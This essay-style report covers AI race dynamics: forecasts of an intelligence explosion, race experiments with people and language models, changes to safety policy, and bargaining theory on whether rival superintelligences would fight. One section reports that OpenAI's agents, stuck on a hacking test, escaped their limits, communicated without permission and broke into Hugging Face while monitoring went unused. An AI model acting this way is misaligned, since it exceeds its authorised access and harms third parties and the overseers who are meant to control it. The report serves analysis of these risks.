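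Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Its loss measures how badly the model predicts text it has not seen. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) analyses this loss for 13 OpenAI models on a fixed sample of OpenAI's own code. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, or 7.1 times as fast.

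This does not mean that OpenAI's research became seven times faster. A simpler explanation, from gw, is that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then solved the problem and applied two years of ordinary human research at once, with plenty of spare computing power. If so, the curve should flatten when the backlog runs out, whereas if AI is driving the fall, it should continue or steepen. Data from 2027 may help show which explanation is right. The loss also does not measure the effects of reinforcement learning, the second stage of training, in which models learn to solve problems and write code.

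General indexes of capability have not broken their trend in the same way. METR's tentative explanation, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), is that models differ in how much they benefit from longer answers. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that the abilities that matter for AI research are becoming harder to measure as they improve.

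### Kokotajlo and Erdil on the odds of a runaway

Informed people draw different conclusions from this evidence. *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, November 2026) brought together Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project and Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind. Kokotajlo gave a more than 50 percent chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029, while Erdil gave it a 10 to 20 percent chance.

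Forecasters disagree mainly about whether better software alone could sustain runaway progress. In that case, a lab would have a fixed stock of chips and roughly fixed data from the outside world, but each model would use them more efficiently to find the next improvement. Erdil describes the result as something like ten years of progress in six months, and does not think the evidence is good enough to expect it. Kokotajlo thinks labs are slightly more likely than not to fully automate AI research in 2027, and that progress will then probably accelerate a lot. He expects superintelligence that year, whereas Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040. Christiano gives about a one in three chance of superintelligence within a year if nobody slows down.

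If Kokotajlo is right, many projects could stay level only if they entered the intelligence explosion at almost the same time. If ten years of progress took six months, a three-month lead would equal five years of progress at the old pace. A Chinese lab seven months behind, the average gap in Epoch AI's index, would begin its own explosion a month after the leader's had ended. It might still catch up if progress then stalled, but the leader would have had seven months to prevent that.

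In the scenario Erdil considers more likely, chips and data from the outside world limit every lab's progress. Labs with similar amounts of computing power would stay roughly level, a lead of a few months would not grow, and followers would have time to copy what they missed. Several powers would then probably reach superintelligence, but the race would last much longer and stay dangerously close.

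Kokotajlo and Erdil both think the world needs a plan even at the lower probability, and that antagonising China is a mistake if superintelligence will require a global treaty. A lab that accepted Erdil's estimate might still keep racing, because it would see a 10 to 20 percent chance that a lead of a few months could be decisive.

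## What experiments, exercises and company conduct show

The formal race models show when competitors gain by cutting safety, but not whether people actually cut it. Some evidence on that comes from experimental games, role-playing exercises, a race among biologists and, in 2026, the conduct of the AI companies.

### People in a simulated AI race

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, had 338 people play an online race in pairs, with each player running a company. In each round, both players chose at the same time between safe development, which moved them forward 1 step, and unsafe development, which moved them forward 1.5 steps and earned more points that round. From the fifth round on, each round had a 20 percent chance of being the last, so the average race lasted nine rounds. The player ahead at the end won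 100 points, and tied players split the prize.

Unsafe steps exposed the winner, but not the loser, to a setback that wiped out all their points. The risk rose with the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen unsafe development, to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent depending on the group.

Even when the maximum was 90 percent, each player had an incentive to be a little reckless if the other stayed safe. If both players stayed safe for nine rounds, each got 9 points plus half the prize, or 59 in all. A player who took one unsafe step against a safe rival would win the whole prize with only a 10 percent risk of a setback, for an average of about 99 points.

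People often chose the unsafe step in all three groups. The researchers had predicted that players would be more careful when the maximum risk was 90 percent than when it was 60 percent, and that their general attitude to risk would affect their choices. The data supported neither prediction. The researchers then looked for other patterns and found that people responded to their rival's moves. When a player was level with their rival and had just played safe, an unsafe move by the rival multiplied the odds of an unsafe reply by about 1.8.

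The evidence about falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. When both players had just played safe, each extra step of lead was associated with about a quarter lower odds of an unsafe choice, so players who were behind took more risks. But this result is barely statistically significant, and it is not significant if the analysis leaves out each player's first-round choice. For players who had just made an unsafe move against a safe rival, the estimate is slightly in the opposite direction. Fernández Domingos and Han suggest that players took more risks because they feared falling behind. A simpler explanation is that, under the game's rules, a player who expected to lose could collect the higher pay for unsafe steps with no risk of a setback.

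Everyone in the experiment had a rival, so it cannot show how much more careful people would have been without one. Only the winner's points were at risk, whereas an AI catastrophe would harm everyone. The best-supported finding is that people in a race tend to act recklessly when their rivals do, which makes mutual restraint fragile in the models where rivals watch each other.

### Language models in the same game

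In August 2026, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, gave the same game to seven language models and compared them with 340 of the human records. These are the shares of unsafe choices in the first five rounds:

| Player | Unsafe choices |
|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 33% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 54% |
| People | 56% |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 73% |
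| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 83% |

The seventh model, Gemini-3.5-Flash-Lite, fell between the other two Gemini models.

GPT-5.4-nano's average is close to the human one, but people and models played differently. The researchers sorted the records into eleven common patterns of play. People showed all eleven, while Claude Opus 5 showed only two, both of which began with a safe move by each side, and 95 percent of GPT-5-nano's records fell into three. A rival's last move was the best predictor of what people and Claude Sonnet 5 did next. The best predictor was the gap between the players for GPT-5-nano and the maximum risk for two of the Gemini models.

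In races with three to five players, adding competitors did not steadily raise the share of unsafe choices. The effect of trailing depended on how the prompt described the company's executive. With no description, GPT-5-nano made unsafe choices 20 percent of the time when leading and 33 percent when last, roughly as expected if fear drives risk-taking. When the prompt gave the executive a high appetite for risk, the order reversed, to 63 percent when leading and 50 percent when last.

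Some of these choices may not reflect any strategy. Pham and colleagues tested how well one small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, understood the game. It recalled the rules correctly 97 percent of the time, but correctly worked out how a move would change the state of the race only 22 percent of the time and the expected payoff only 17 percent. The researchers also replaced the words "safe" and "unsafe" with the letters P and Q and varied the story about the race. Changing the story changed the model's choices when P meant safe, but not when Q did, although the game was identical. They didn't test the other models as fully, so nobody knows how many had similar trouble.

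This matters if companies take strategic advice from models. An executive could get cautious or reckless advice depending on which model they asked and how they described themselves. The advice might sound well reasoned even if the model had miscalculated the payoffs. Rivals who consulted the same model might also all make the same choice. That could help if the model favoured a safe opening, as Claude Opus 5 did, but could start a race if it behaved like the Gemini models. Human advisers vary more, so a group of them is more likely to include someone who disagrees.

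The danger is still hypothetical. Most of the tested models were small, cheap versions, and newer ones are much stronger. Choosing a move in a game also differs from advising a board that can ask questions and check the arithmetic.

### The Intelligence Rising exercise

Intelligence Rising, a role-playing exercise about the future of AI, includes governments, spies and treaties, which people playing a company in an online experiment don't have to deal with. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws on 43 sessions of the exercise, almost 200 hours of play, held between September 2020 and July 2024.

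A typical session had 8 to 12 players in four teams, two running the United States and China and two running technology companies. A turn covered about two years. Each team chose two policy actions, such as signing a treaty or spying on a rival, and decided which AI research to pursue. Teams made these choices without knowing what the others had chosen, and could keep their own secret. A facilitator then worked out the results of all the moves together, using dice to decide some results. The most advanced technology in the game was "radically transformative AI", which would change society as much as farming or the steam engine did.

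In a game simulating AI development, several teams often built advanced AI on the same final turn. Each then rolled dice to determine whether its system was safe, and a single failure ruined the outcome for everyone. Companies spent much of the game telling governments that safety was important while putting off their own safety research until near the end. In quite a few sessions, the side that was behind attacked to stop the leader. Teams rarely made treaties to slow down or develop the technology together, and usually at least one team secretly broke them.

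No team delayed deployment because of safety concerns, although facilitators explicitly offered the choice in almost every session and many of the players already knew about the risks of AI. Some groups did agree to pause earlier, before anyone had built the most advanced systems. Those sessions often ended better, which fits the argument that restraint has to start early.

But the exercise is weak evidence of what real companies would do. Its designers set it up so that companies would race ahead unless governments intervened. Real companies may well do that, but the sessions can't confirm it. The game also ends after a few hours, so teams that go ahead on the last turn never have to live with the consequences, while holding back means giving up their chance to win.

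Three people helped design the game, ran the sessions and wrote the study with a fourth author, who led discussions of what the three remembered. The three had wide discretion over what each move achieved, and filled in a record form for only 17 of the 43 sessions. The players were mostly young, educated people from Europe and North America, and five sessions were held at conferences of effective altruism, a movement with a strong interest in AI risk. The exercise is most useful for finding ways a plan could fail, such as a laggard attacking before the leader finishes, but it cannot be used to estimate how often such failures would happen.

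### A measured race in biology

Structural biologists work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins and other large molecules, and they compete to publish each one first. They deposit their results in the Protein Data Bank, which records objective measures of quality, so outsiders can check whether rivalry led to worse work. *Race to the Bottom* (Hill and Stein, 2025) found that scientists competed more over the most promising structures, finished them faster, and produced lower-quality results.

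The pattern was weaker among scientists whose jobs gave them less reason to care about publishing first. This suggests that rivalry was at least partly responsible, though the most promising molecules might also be harder to study well. Hill and Stein explain the pattern as a trade-off in which a scientist who keeps improving a result risks losing the credit for it. They estimate that improving the low-quality structures would have cost between 1.5 and 8.8 billion dollars since the databank opened in 1971.

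The scientists rushed even though losing did them only modest harm. In a companion study, *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science*, Hill and Stein (2023) found that winners got more attention but teams beaten to a result were only 2.6 percent less likely to publish. AI companies that expect the winner to take most of the market would have a stronger reason to hurry.

However, a poor protein structure is much easier to correct than an AI catastrophe, and it mostly harms other scientists who rely on it. The biologists' conduct is therefore good evidence that real competitors sacrifice quality for speed, but not that they would knowingly endanger themselves.

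### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

Company conduct is harder to interpret than an experiment, because nobody can observe how the same companies would have acted in 2026 without rivals. An episode is good evidence of competitive pressure if a company knew a precaution was worth taking and gave it up because of a competitor. Misjudging the danger or failing to pass on a warning is an ordinary error that a company without rivals could also make.

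In 2023 Anthropic promised not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable. It withdrew that promise in February 2026. Its new *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) argues that if one developer paused while others continued without strong safeguards, the least careful would set the pace and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that an Anthropic executive said it made no sense to make such commitments alone "if competitors are blazing ahead".

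In announcing the change, Anthropic (2026) also gave reasons that have less to do with rivals. Tests often could not show whether a model had crossed a danger threshold. For example, Anthropic's models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer rule out a serious risk but could not prove one either. The political climate had turned against regulation. A single company might also be unable to build some of the safeguards needed for stronger models, such as security good enough to stop the most capable state hackers.

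This is the clearest case so far of a leading AI company citing competition as a reason to weaken a safety promise. But as Williams and Freund point out in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organisation GovAI, the company kept its existing safeguards and weakened only its commitment to stronger ones in future. Anthropic wrote that the situation it feared, in which it paused while reckless rivals went on, had not yet arisen. A company might also drop an expensive promise whether or not it had rivals, and blaming competition is less embarrassing than admitting to the cost.

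It is also unclear how firmly Anthropic had committed itself. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, says in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (Karnofsky, 2026) that the company could always revise the policy, and that earlier versions warned it might do so if other developers didn't make similar commitments. But one person replying to his post recalled Anthropic employees describing the policy as an explicit commitment that outsiders should hold the company to. Williams and Freund already thought Anthropic was unlikely to pause. They add that the old rules gave the company a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so would trigger costly safeguards or a pause.

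Anthropic's remaining promise is conditional. It says it will delay a highly capable model until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, as long as it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. It will also delay if all its close competitors have strong safety measures and its own are worse. It does not promise to delay in a close race against careless rivals, which is the most dangerous situation in the formal models. These rules resemble how a leader behaves in those models.

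The old policy had some influence on competitors. According to Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of the first version, and Williams and Freund count 11 companies that have followed it. In May 2025 Anthropic switched on safeguards against the use of its models for chemical and biological weapons, at a reasonable cost. So companies seem willing to copy one another's precautions while these are affordable, but reluctant to promise expensive ones alone. Williams and Freund worry that others will now copy the retreat too.

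### The escape of OpenAI's agents

The break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents looks more like ordinary error. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents were taking a very hard test of hacking ability in July 2026, and some of the tasks may have had no solution. Agents that got stuck looked for answers on other people's systems. Earlier training had sometimes rewarded one of the models involved for getting round its restrictions.

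OpenAI had not applied the full safeguards from its public products to these tests, which were partly meant to find out what the models could do. It already had a monitoring system but was not using it on the tests. OpenAI estimates that the current version of that system would have raised the alarm more than a day before the agents entered Hugging Face. Staff had also missed warnings. In late May, one team noticed agents communicating without permission and reaching the internet, but the people who handled a related security problem in early July did not know how serious this was. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a security tool raised an alert on 27 June and that the staff on duty let the test continue.

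Nothing in these accounts shows that anyone kept the test running to beat a competitor. A merged or government-run project could have made all of these mistakes. Rivalry may still have contributed, because people in a hurry have less time to follow up on odd behaviour. A company would also be slow to admit that it had been rushing. Anthropic and Meta later said that their models had also hacked real systems during tests. That could mean all three companies were under the same pressure, or that none of them yet knew how to contain such capable agents.

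### Companies that held models back

Competition does not always stop companies from giving up sales or research time to avoid harm. In April 2026 Anthropic, citing the hacking ability of Claude Mythos Preview, gave the model only to selected organisations so that they could secure their software. The company was not merely inventing a danger to advertise its product. Epoch AI's review *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) found a real jump in the model's ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, though the practical gain in finding them was unclear.

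The restriction may also have made commercial sense. It won Anthropic attention and gave important customers early access, and widespread hacking by the model's users would have badly hurt its business. The restriction did not last long. In June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, to everyone, with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model. A developer that restricts sales can still use the model for its own research, so it may lose revenue without falling behind its rivals. Restricting a release is therefore only weak evidence that a company would slow development.

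OpenAI's response to its own incident is better evidence, because it interrupted training. The company stopped one stage of training on its latest models for two weeks, moved staff to safety and security, and kept its largest planned run of that kind on hold. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) adds that new safeguards would increase the computing power needed for parts of training by an average of 20 percent. OpenAI also delayed its Astra model, which had not taken part in the break-in but had worrying hacking abilities. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that this may have been the first time a leading developer committed to slowing progress on one of its models over such concerns.

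OpenAI had selfish reasons for caution. The agents had broken into its own network as well as other companies', and by late August Alabama's attorney general had sent it a subpoena. Even a firm with no concern for the public might have paused. The episode shows that a company in a close race will accept some delay when it bears much of the danger itself. It is weaker evidence about dangers that fall mostly on others, and in the models, competitors are most careless about those.

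The restrictions on Astra may also have slowed OpenAI's progress less than the announcements suggested, since researchers shifted most of the freed computing power to other models. By the start of September, OpenAI was planning a limited release of Astra, which Fortune (2026) describes as the first model the company intended to release after placing it in its "critical" category for hacking.

Anthropic, OpenAI's main rival, did not pause in return. It said that its own safeguards prevented the kind of behaviour that might require a pause, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). It may have been right, but every developer has a reason to believe this about its own systems. The leading companies backed proposals for slower development that autumn, but the two-week pause was too short to show whether any of them would keep waiting while a competitor pulled ahead.

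## Whether rival superintelligences would stay at peace

If the race ends without a disaster, several superintelligent powers of similar strength may have to coexist, with no higher authority to settle their disputes. These powers could be states, companies or AI systems that no longer obey either. Some people expect them to keep one another in check. Others expect the balance to end in war, or in a catastrophe that one reckless actor causes alone.

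### The case for many powers

*Two AI Futures to Choose From* (Naam, 2026) contrasts a single, perfectly designed superintelligence with a messy world in which almost everyone can use powerful AI. Safety in the first future depends on the designers getting everything right, while safety in the second depends on checks and balances and on billions of people being able to defend themselves. Naam expects accidents and misuse in the second but still prefers it, because concentrated power caused some of the worst catastrophes of the last century. Naam thinks that anyone who would concentrate power again for fear of a runaway AI needs extremely strong evidence, and that their evidence so far consists mostly of thought experiments. The escape of OpenAI's agents in the same month provides some real-world evidence for that fear, although those agents were far from superintelligent.

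*Multipolar AI is Underrated*, an essay from the Foresight Institute, which funds work on decentralised technology, describes how a single controlling organisation could go wrong. It might impose its values permanently. Ruthless people would fight their way to the top, since no other organisation would offer comparable power. It would probably test its AI less thoroughly than many rivals and outsiders would, so a deceptive system could fool it more easily. Other states might attack with their existing weapons if they expected one project to take over the world. Dividing power makes each position less worth seizing, because a coup inside one of five equal powers wins only a fifth of the total.

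The essay also borrows an idea from computer security. seL4, the core of an operating system, lets each component reach only the parts of the machine it needs, so a hacker who breaks into one component cannot take over the rest. A world of many powers would be similarly safe if one of them could fail without ruining the others.

Whether several powers are safer than one depends on whether the good ones can contain the bad ones. Suppose each power has a 10 percent chance of turning tyrannical or losing control of its AI, independently of the others. With one power, the chance of disaster is 10 percent. With five, if one good power is enough to contain the rest, disaster happens only when all five go wrong, which has a 0.001 percent chance. If one bad power is enough to cause disaster, the chance is 41 percent.

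Naam's historical evidence doesn't show which case applies. Plural societies have done well partly because police and courts have authority over their citizens. Superintelligent powers would be under no such authority, so the better precedent is relations among states, which have included two world wars.

### Why rational rivals fight

Superintelligent powers would presumably know that wars are wasteful. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon asks why rational states fight when they could agree on the likely result and avoid the destruction.

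Suppose two equal powers, A and B, are dividing a resource worth 100. If they fight, each has a 50 percent chance of taking all of it, and fighting costs each of them 10. War is then worth

0.5 × 100 − 10 = 40

to each. Both therefore prefer any split that gives each side more than 40, such as 50–50 or 55–45. Unequal powers also have such a range of bargains, only with different limits. Fearon shows that the range always exists if the two sides can divide the stakes finely and would not rather gamble than take a sure share of the same average value.

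The less each side would lose in a war, the narrower the range of bargains both would accept. Clifton points out in *When would AGIs engage in conflict?* that a conflict may do great harm to people but little to the AIs that fight it. An AI with backup copies and a robot army might lose very little in a war that killed millions of people. If each side expected to lose 1 instead of 10 by fighting, the range would shrink from 40–60 to 49–51, and a small misjudgement could leave no bargain that both sides would accept.

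Fearon finds three things that could stop rational powers from reaching a bargain: they may hide their strength, be unable to keep their promises, or be unable to divide what they want. He considers the first two much more important than the third.

### Hidden strength

If A and B each expect to win with 80 percent probability, each thinks war is worth 70, so no split of 100 can satisfy both. Two perfectly rational powers with the same information would agree on the odds, so at least one must know something the other does not. Talking may not help, because each side gets a better deal by exaggerating its strength.

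A state can also lose an advantage by telling its rival the truth. Before the war of 1904, Russia refused to make real concessions to Japan, partly because its leaders thought Japan was too weak to attack. Japan had better spies and a more accurate idea of how well its army would fight. But the Russians would have had no reason to believe a boast, and if Japan had explained how it planned to win, the plan might no longer have worked.

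Superintelligence would reduce honest mistakes about each side's odds of winning a war. Fearon suspects that such mistakes may be a more important cause of war than military secrets. He knows of no clear case in which leaders took a rival's firmness in a crisis as a sign that their own side was less likely to win. If his suspicion is right, better forecasters could prevent many wars.

Rival powers would still have secrets. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* applies Fearon's theory of war to superintelligence and notes that satellites can reveal tanks and data centres but not the algorithms running in those data centres. A breakthrough could change the odds of winning overnight without changing anything a rival can see. The power that made the breakthrough might also be unable to prove it safely, because demonstrating an attack on a rival's computers would show the rival which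 flaw to repair.

### A war to stop a rival's rise

Now suppose that A and B know everything about each other, including that A will soon have a 90 percent chance of winning a war. They divide the resource in proportion to their chances and divide it again whenever these change. B can strike now, while the odds are even, or wait:

| A's future chance of winning | B's share if it waits | B's payoff if it strikes now |
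|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50 | 40 |
| 60% | 40 | 40 |
| 75% | 25 | 40 |
| 90% | 10 | 40 |

B prefers to strike if it expects its chances of winning to fall by more than 10 percentage points, because that is how much it would lose by fighting. Once A's chance of winning reaches 90 percent, hard bargaining would not help B much, because A would expect 80 from a war and so would never concede more than 20.

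B strikes because it would dislike the peace that A could later impose, even if it does not fear an attack. A need not be greedy or hostile for this to happen. A would gladly promise to keep the split at 50–50 forever, since a war now would leave it with only 40, and B would accept if it believed the promise. But B can foresee that once A is stronger, breaking the promise would raise A's share from 50 to 90.

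The promise need not be perfectly reliable. If B thinks A will keep it with probability h, waiting is worth

50h + 10(1 − h),

which exceeds 40 when h is above 75 percent. If fighting cost each side 30, striking would be worth only 20, and B would need just 25 percent confidence. Suspicion works the same way. Even if A were not getting stronger at all, B would strike if it saw more than a 25 percent chance that A was about to make a secret breakthrough of this size. Secrecy and broken promises are therefore more dangerous together than either is alone.

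A might try to compensate B in advance by giving it everything the resource yields until the balance of power shifts. This would satisfy B only if at least a third of the resource's total value arrived before the shift. If the shift takes decades, that much might arrive. But if an AI breakthrough changes the balance within months, and the powers are dividing the next century's economic output, almost none of the value arrives in time. Such a rapid shift is the clearest way superintelligence could make war more likely.

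Fearon quotes the historian A. J. P. Taylor's judgement that every war between the great powers from 1848 to 1918 began as a preventive war. In 1914, German leaders feared that Russia would soon be too strong to resist in the Balkans. Fearon doubts that this fear alone caused the First World War, but thinks it made Germany more willing to risk war.

A rising power can also give away some of its new strength. European states that gained territory sometimes let their rivals gain some too, which reduced the rivals' reason to attack. An AI power could similarly share its breakthrough. If sharing kept its future chance of winning from rising above 60 percent, its rival B would gain nothing by striking.

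Having more than two powers could help keep the peace, since the others might promise to defend a power if a rival broke its word to it. But they would have to remain strong enough to do so after the rival's breakthrough. Five powers also form ten pairs, and a sudden shift in relative strength within any pair could start a war.

### The advantage of striking first

A surprise attack can be tempting even if neither power is rising. Suppose whoever strikes first has a 65 percent chance of winning. Each then expects 55 from a surprise attack, and no split of 100 gives both 55. Peace between A and B can hold only if the side that strikes first wins no more than 60 percent of the time. Fearon compares such rivals to two gunslingers who would both like to live in peace but cannot trust each other not to shoot from behind. Repeated dealings do not build trust, since the victim of a successful attack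 never gets to retaliate.

Fearon thinks that the advantage of striking first has rarely, if ever, been large enough to rule out peace, and that it more often makes other disputes harder to settle. Bostrom notes in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) that many strategists believe the Cold War became more stable once both superpowers could retaliate after a nuclear attack, for example from submarines that the enemy could not find. Hidden data centres and backup copies might give rival superintelligences similar protection. But if a cyberattack could disable all of these within minutes, the rivals would again face the gunslingers' problem.

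### Whether AI could make promises binding

Advanced AIs might be able to make believable promises in ways that states never could. *Multipolar AI is Underrated* describes research by Andrew Critch and colleagues on programs that can read each other's code. If one program can see that the other will cooperate, it can safely cooperate too. In *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure*, DiGiovanni and Clifton extend this work to programs that also have secrets and can reveal them on agreed conditions. In principle, this would address both of Fearon's main causes of war.

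In practice, B would have to know that A was really running the code it had shown B, and that A could not replace that code later. But an AI that keeps improving itself replaces its code all the time. If people still control the AI, reading its code reveals little about what they will order it to do.

*Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* suggests two remedies for that last difficulty. Better lie detection could show whether leaders intend to keep a treaty. Or a country could build a superintelligence that refuses to help it disempower other nations. This would reassure rivals only if they could verify the refusal and the owner could not train it out of the AI. The essay puts the chance that the first country with superintelligence gains a decisive advantage at more than 50 percent, and nobody could punish a country with that advantage for breaking its word. The safeguards would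 therefore have to be in place before the balance shifted, when each power would be reluctant to accept inspection by its rivals.

If bargaining fails anyway, rivals could try to limit the damage. *CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, from the Center on Long-Term Risk, describes agreements for doing this. One version leaves no party worse off than if it had given in to the other's demands. Suppose A and B each demand 70 out of 100, and a war would do 50 worth of damage to each. Without the agreement, they fight and each gets nothing on average. With it, each gets at least 30. The guarantee depends on assumptions that the researchers still want to relax or understand better.

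### Stakes that are hard to divide

Fearon points out that rivals can usually make a deal even over stakes that look impossible to share, such as the Spanish throne in 1870. Only one prince could take it, and the dispute led to the Franco-Prussian War, but rivals in such disputes can usually compensate the loser with money or concessions elsewhere, or draw lots. Mafia families have allocated construction contracts by lottery to avoid fighting over them.

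World domination may be the hardest prize for superintelligent powers to divide. They could hold a lottery for it, but the loser would do better to fight, if it still could, than to let the winner take over. Powell (2006) argues in *War as a Commitment Problem* that indivisible stakes are really commitment problems. If so, binding promises would solve this problem too.

The thing rivals bargain over can also be a source of strength. In 1939 Finland refused to give the Soviet Union some tiny islands, partly because it feared that Stalin would use them to demand more, and the Soviet Union invaded. Chips and power stations would pose a similar problem for AI rivals, because whoever gave some up would be weaker in the next negotiation. Fearon finds that this leads to war only when even the smallest possible concession abruptly changes the odds of winning. Rivals can hand over chips a few thousand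 at a time and check the balance of power as they go, but they cannot divide a decisive algorithm in this way.

### The balance between attack and defence

Whether several powers could contain a bad one depends on how hard attacking is compared with defending. Van Evera (1998), in *Offense, Defense, and the Causes of War*, argues that war is far more likely when conquest is easy. But the harm from war may not rise steadily as attacking gets easier. *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* models two states and finds that a strong defence is best for both, but that a moderate advantage for the attacker is worse than a large one. With a moderate advantage, states have to arm heavily to deter each other, and any war they fight is large. Wars are more frequent when the advantage is large, but they are quicker and less destructive. Quicker wars would not be much safer, though, if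 one between superintelligences could kill everyone.

AI could change the balance simply by giving both sides more of everything. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, study what happens when attackers and defenders increase their efforts together. In their model of hacking, both sides search the same software for flaws. The defender repairs each flaw it finds, so the attacker can use only those that the defender missed. If the software has 100 flaws and the two sides search independently, the results are:

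| Flaws each side finds | Flaws the attacker can use |
|---|---|
| 10 | 9 |
| 25 | 19 |
| 50 | 25 |
| 75 | 19 |
| 90 | 9 |
| 100 | 0 |

When both sides put more effort into finding flaws, the attacker benefits at first, because the two sides mostly find different ones. With further effort the advantage shifts to the defender, who finds nearly all of them. Garfinkel and Dafoe expect the same pattern in ground invasions, where a small defending army leaves gaps in a long border but a large enough one can cover all of it.

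The defender may need to get very close to the bottom of the table, because one usable flaw is sometimes enough for an attack. When each side has found 99 flaws, the attacker still has about one it can use, on average. The model also leaves out new flaws, even though AI now writes huge amounts of new code. However, two sides with similar AI tools may find the same flaws, which would leave fewer for the attacker.

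Defence does not catch up with every weapon. If a ship fires one defensive missile at each incoming one and hits it 80 percent of the time, about 2 of every 10 enemy missiles get through. If both sides fire 100 times as many, the number getting through rises from about 2 to about 200. The ship cannot form a solid wall of missiles because they would get in one another's way. Drones might form such a wall because they can hover and coordinate, but Garfinkel and Dafoe are unsure.

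Superintelligence would therefore not shift a single balance between attack and defence, because each kind of weapon has its own. A clever attacker would choose whichever weapon was hardest to stop, so good cyberdefence would not keep the peace if biological attacks remained easy. Garfinkel and Dafoe leave attacks with pathogens to future research.

### When any one actor can cause a catastrophe

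A stable balance among the main powers might not be enough to prevent catastrophe. Bostrom compares inventing to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white (good for people) or grey (mixed), but a black one would by default destroy the civilisation that drew it. A nuclear bomb requires several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are hard to make. If, for example, people could have built one from glass, metal and a battery, somebody would have destroyed a city as soon as the method became known, and others would have followed.

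The vulnerable world hypothesis is that continued technological progress will at some point make such devastation extremely likely, unless people govern the world very differently. Today, states cannot stop every crime inside their borders or reliably solve problems that require global cooperation. A few people, whom Bostrom calls the "apocalyptic residual", would also destroy civilisation even if they suffered greatly for it. Bostrom leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

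The argument depends on adding up many small risks. If n people can each cause a catastrophe, and each independently has a probability p of wanting to, the chance that at least one of them does is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

Bostrom thinks more than one person in a million may belong to the apocalyptic residual. With p at one in a million, the formula gives:

| People able to cause a catastrophe | Chance that at least one wants to |
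|---|---|
| 10 | 0.001% |
| 1,000 | 0.1% |
| 100,000 | 9.5% |
| 1 million | 63% |
| 5 million | 99.3% |

Making people nicer would not help much. With 5 million people, halving p, each person's chance of attacking, lowers the chance of at least one attack only from 99.3 to 92 percent. Bostrom similarly guesses that halving the "apocalyptic residual", the people who would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves, might reduce the risk from such technologies by 5 or 10 percent, because nobody knows whether it would take one attacker or thousands.

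This is a more serious objection to Naam's world, where nearly everyone has powerful AI, than to a world with five superintelligent powers that control what their users can do. But each of those five powers may be much more likely than a random person to cause a catastrophe, through a war or an accident. If each has a 1 percent chance of doing so every year, the chance that at least one does is 4.9 percent a year and 63 percent over twenty years. With twenty powers, it is 18 percent a year.

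Bostrom thinks that a general solution would require very effective policing within states and strong global governance. In one scenario, everyone wears a device with cameras and microphones, and AI watches for suspicious behaviour. At $140 per person a year, the system would cost less than 1 percent of the world's economic output. It would also give whoever ran it the kind of power that Naam fears most. Bostrom acknowledges that such measures have serious drawbacks but does not weigh them in the paper.

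### Replies to the vulnerable-world argument

Advocates of a plural world can reply that AI would help far more defenders than attackers. In the example with 5 million people, about five would want to cause a catastrophe. To bring the chance of a catastrophe below 1 percent, defenders would have to stop each attempt with about 99.8 percent probability. That might be possible for an attack that takes months to prepare and leaves traces. But the calculation assumes that each attempt succeeds or fails independently of the others. If everyone relied on the same protective AI, an attacker who found a way around it could tell all the others.

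Wide access also lets more people look for problems. *Multipolar AI is Underrated* notes that the public often finds flaws in a new AI model that its developer's testers missed. It proposes paying for flaws that AI discovers, and making the US National Security Agency disclose the software flaws it has collected so that companies can fix them. But anyone can exploit a flaw before it is fixed, so it matters who gets access first. The restricted release of Claude Mythos Preview gave defenders a head start of about two months. Bostrom recommends speeding up protective technologies and slowing down dangerous ones, so he would also favour giving defenders access first.

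The other main reply is that people have often feared new weapons without the balance changing much. Tabarrok (2023), in *The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes*, observes that attackers and defenders in computing and biology have both become vastly more capable over the last century, with no large shift towards either. Tabarrok also cites death rates from war, which show no clear long-run trend. O'Keefe (2024), in *Thoughts on "The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes"*, accepts that this hints at some kind of stability, but objects that war deaths do not measure the balance. Nuclear weapons, for example, are very hard to defend against, yet they have killed nobody in war since 1945 because states have been afraid to use them. That fear would not stop a person who wanted to die along with everyone else.

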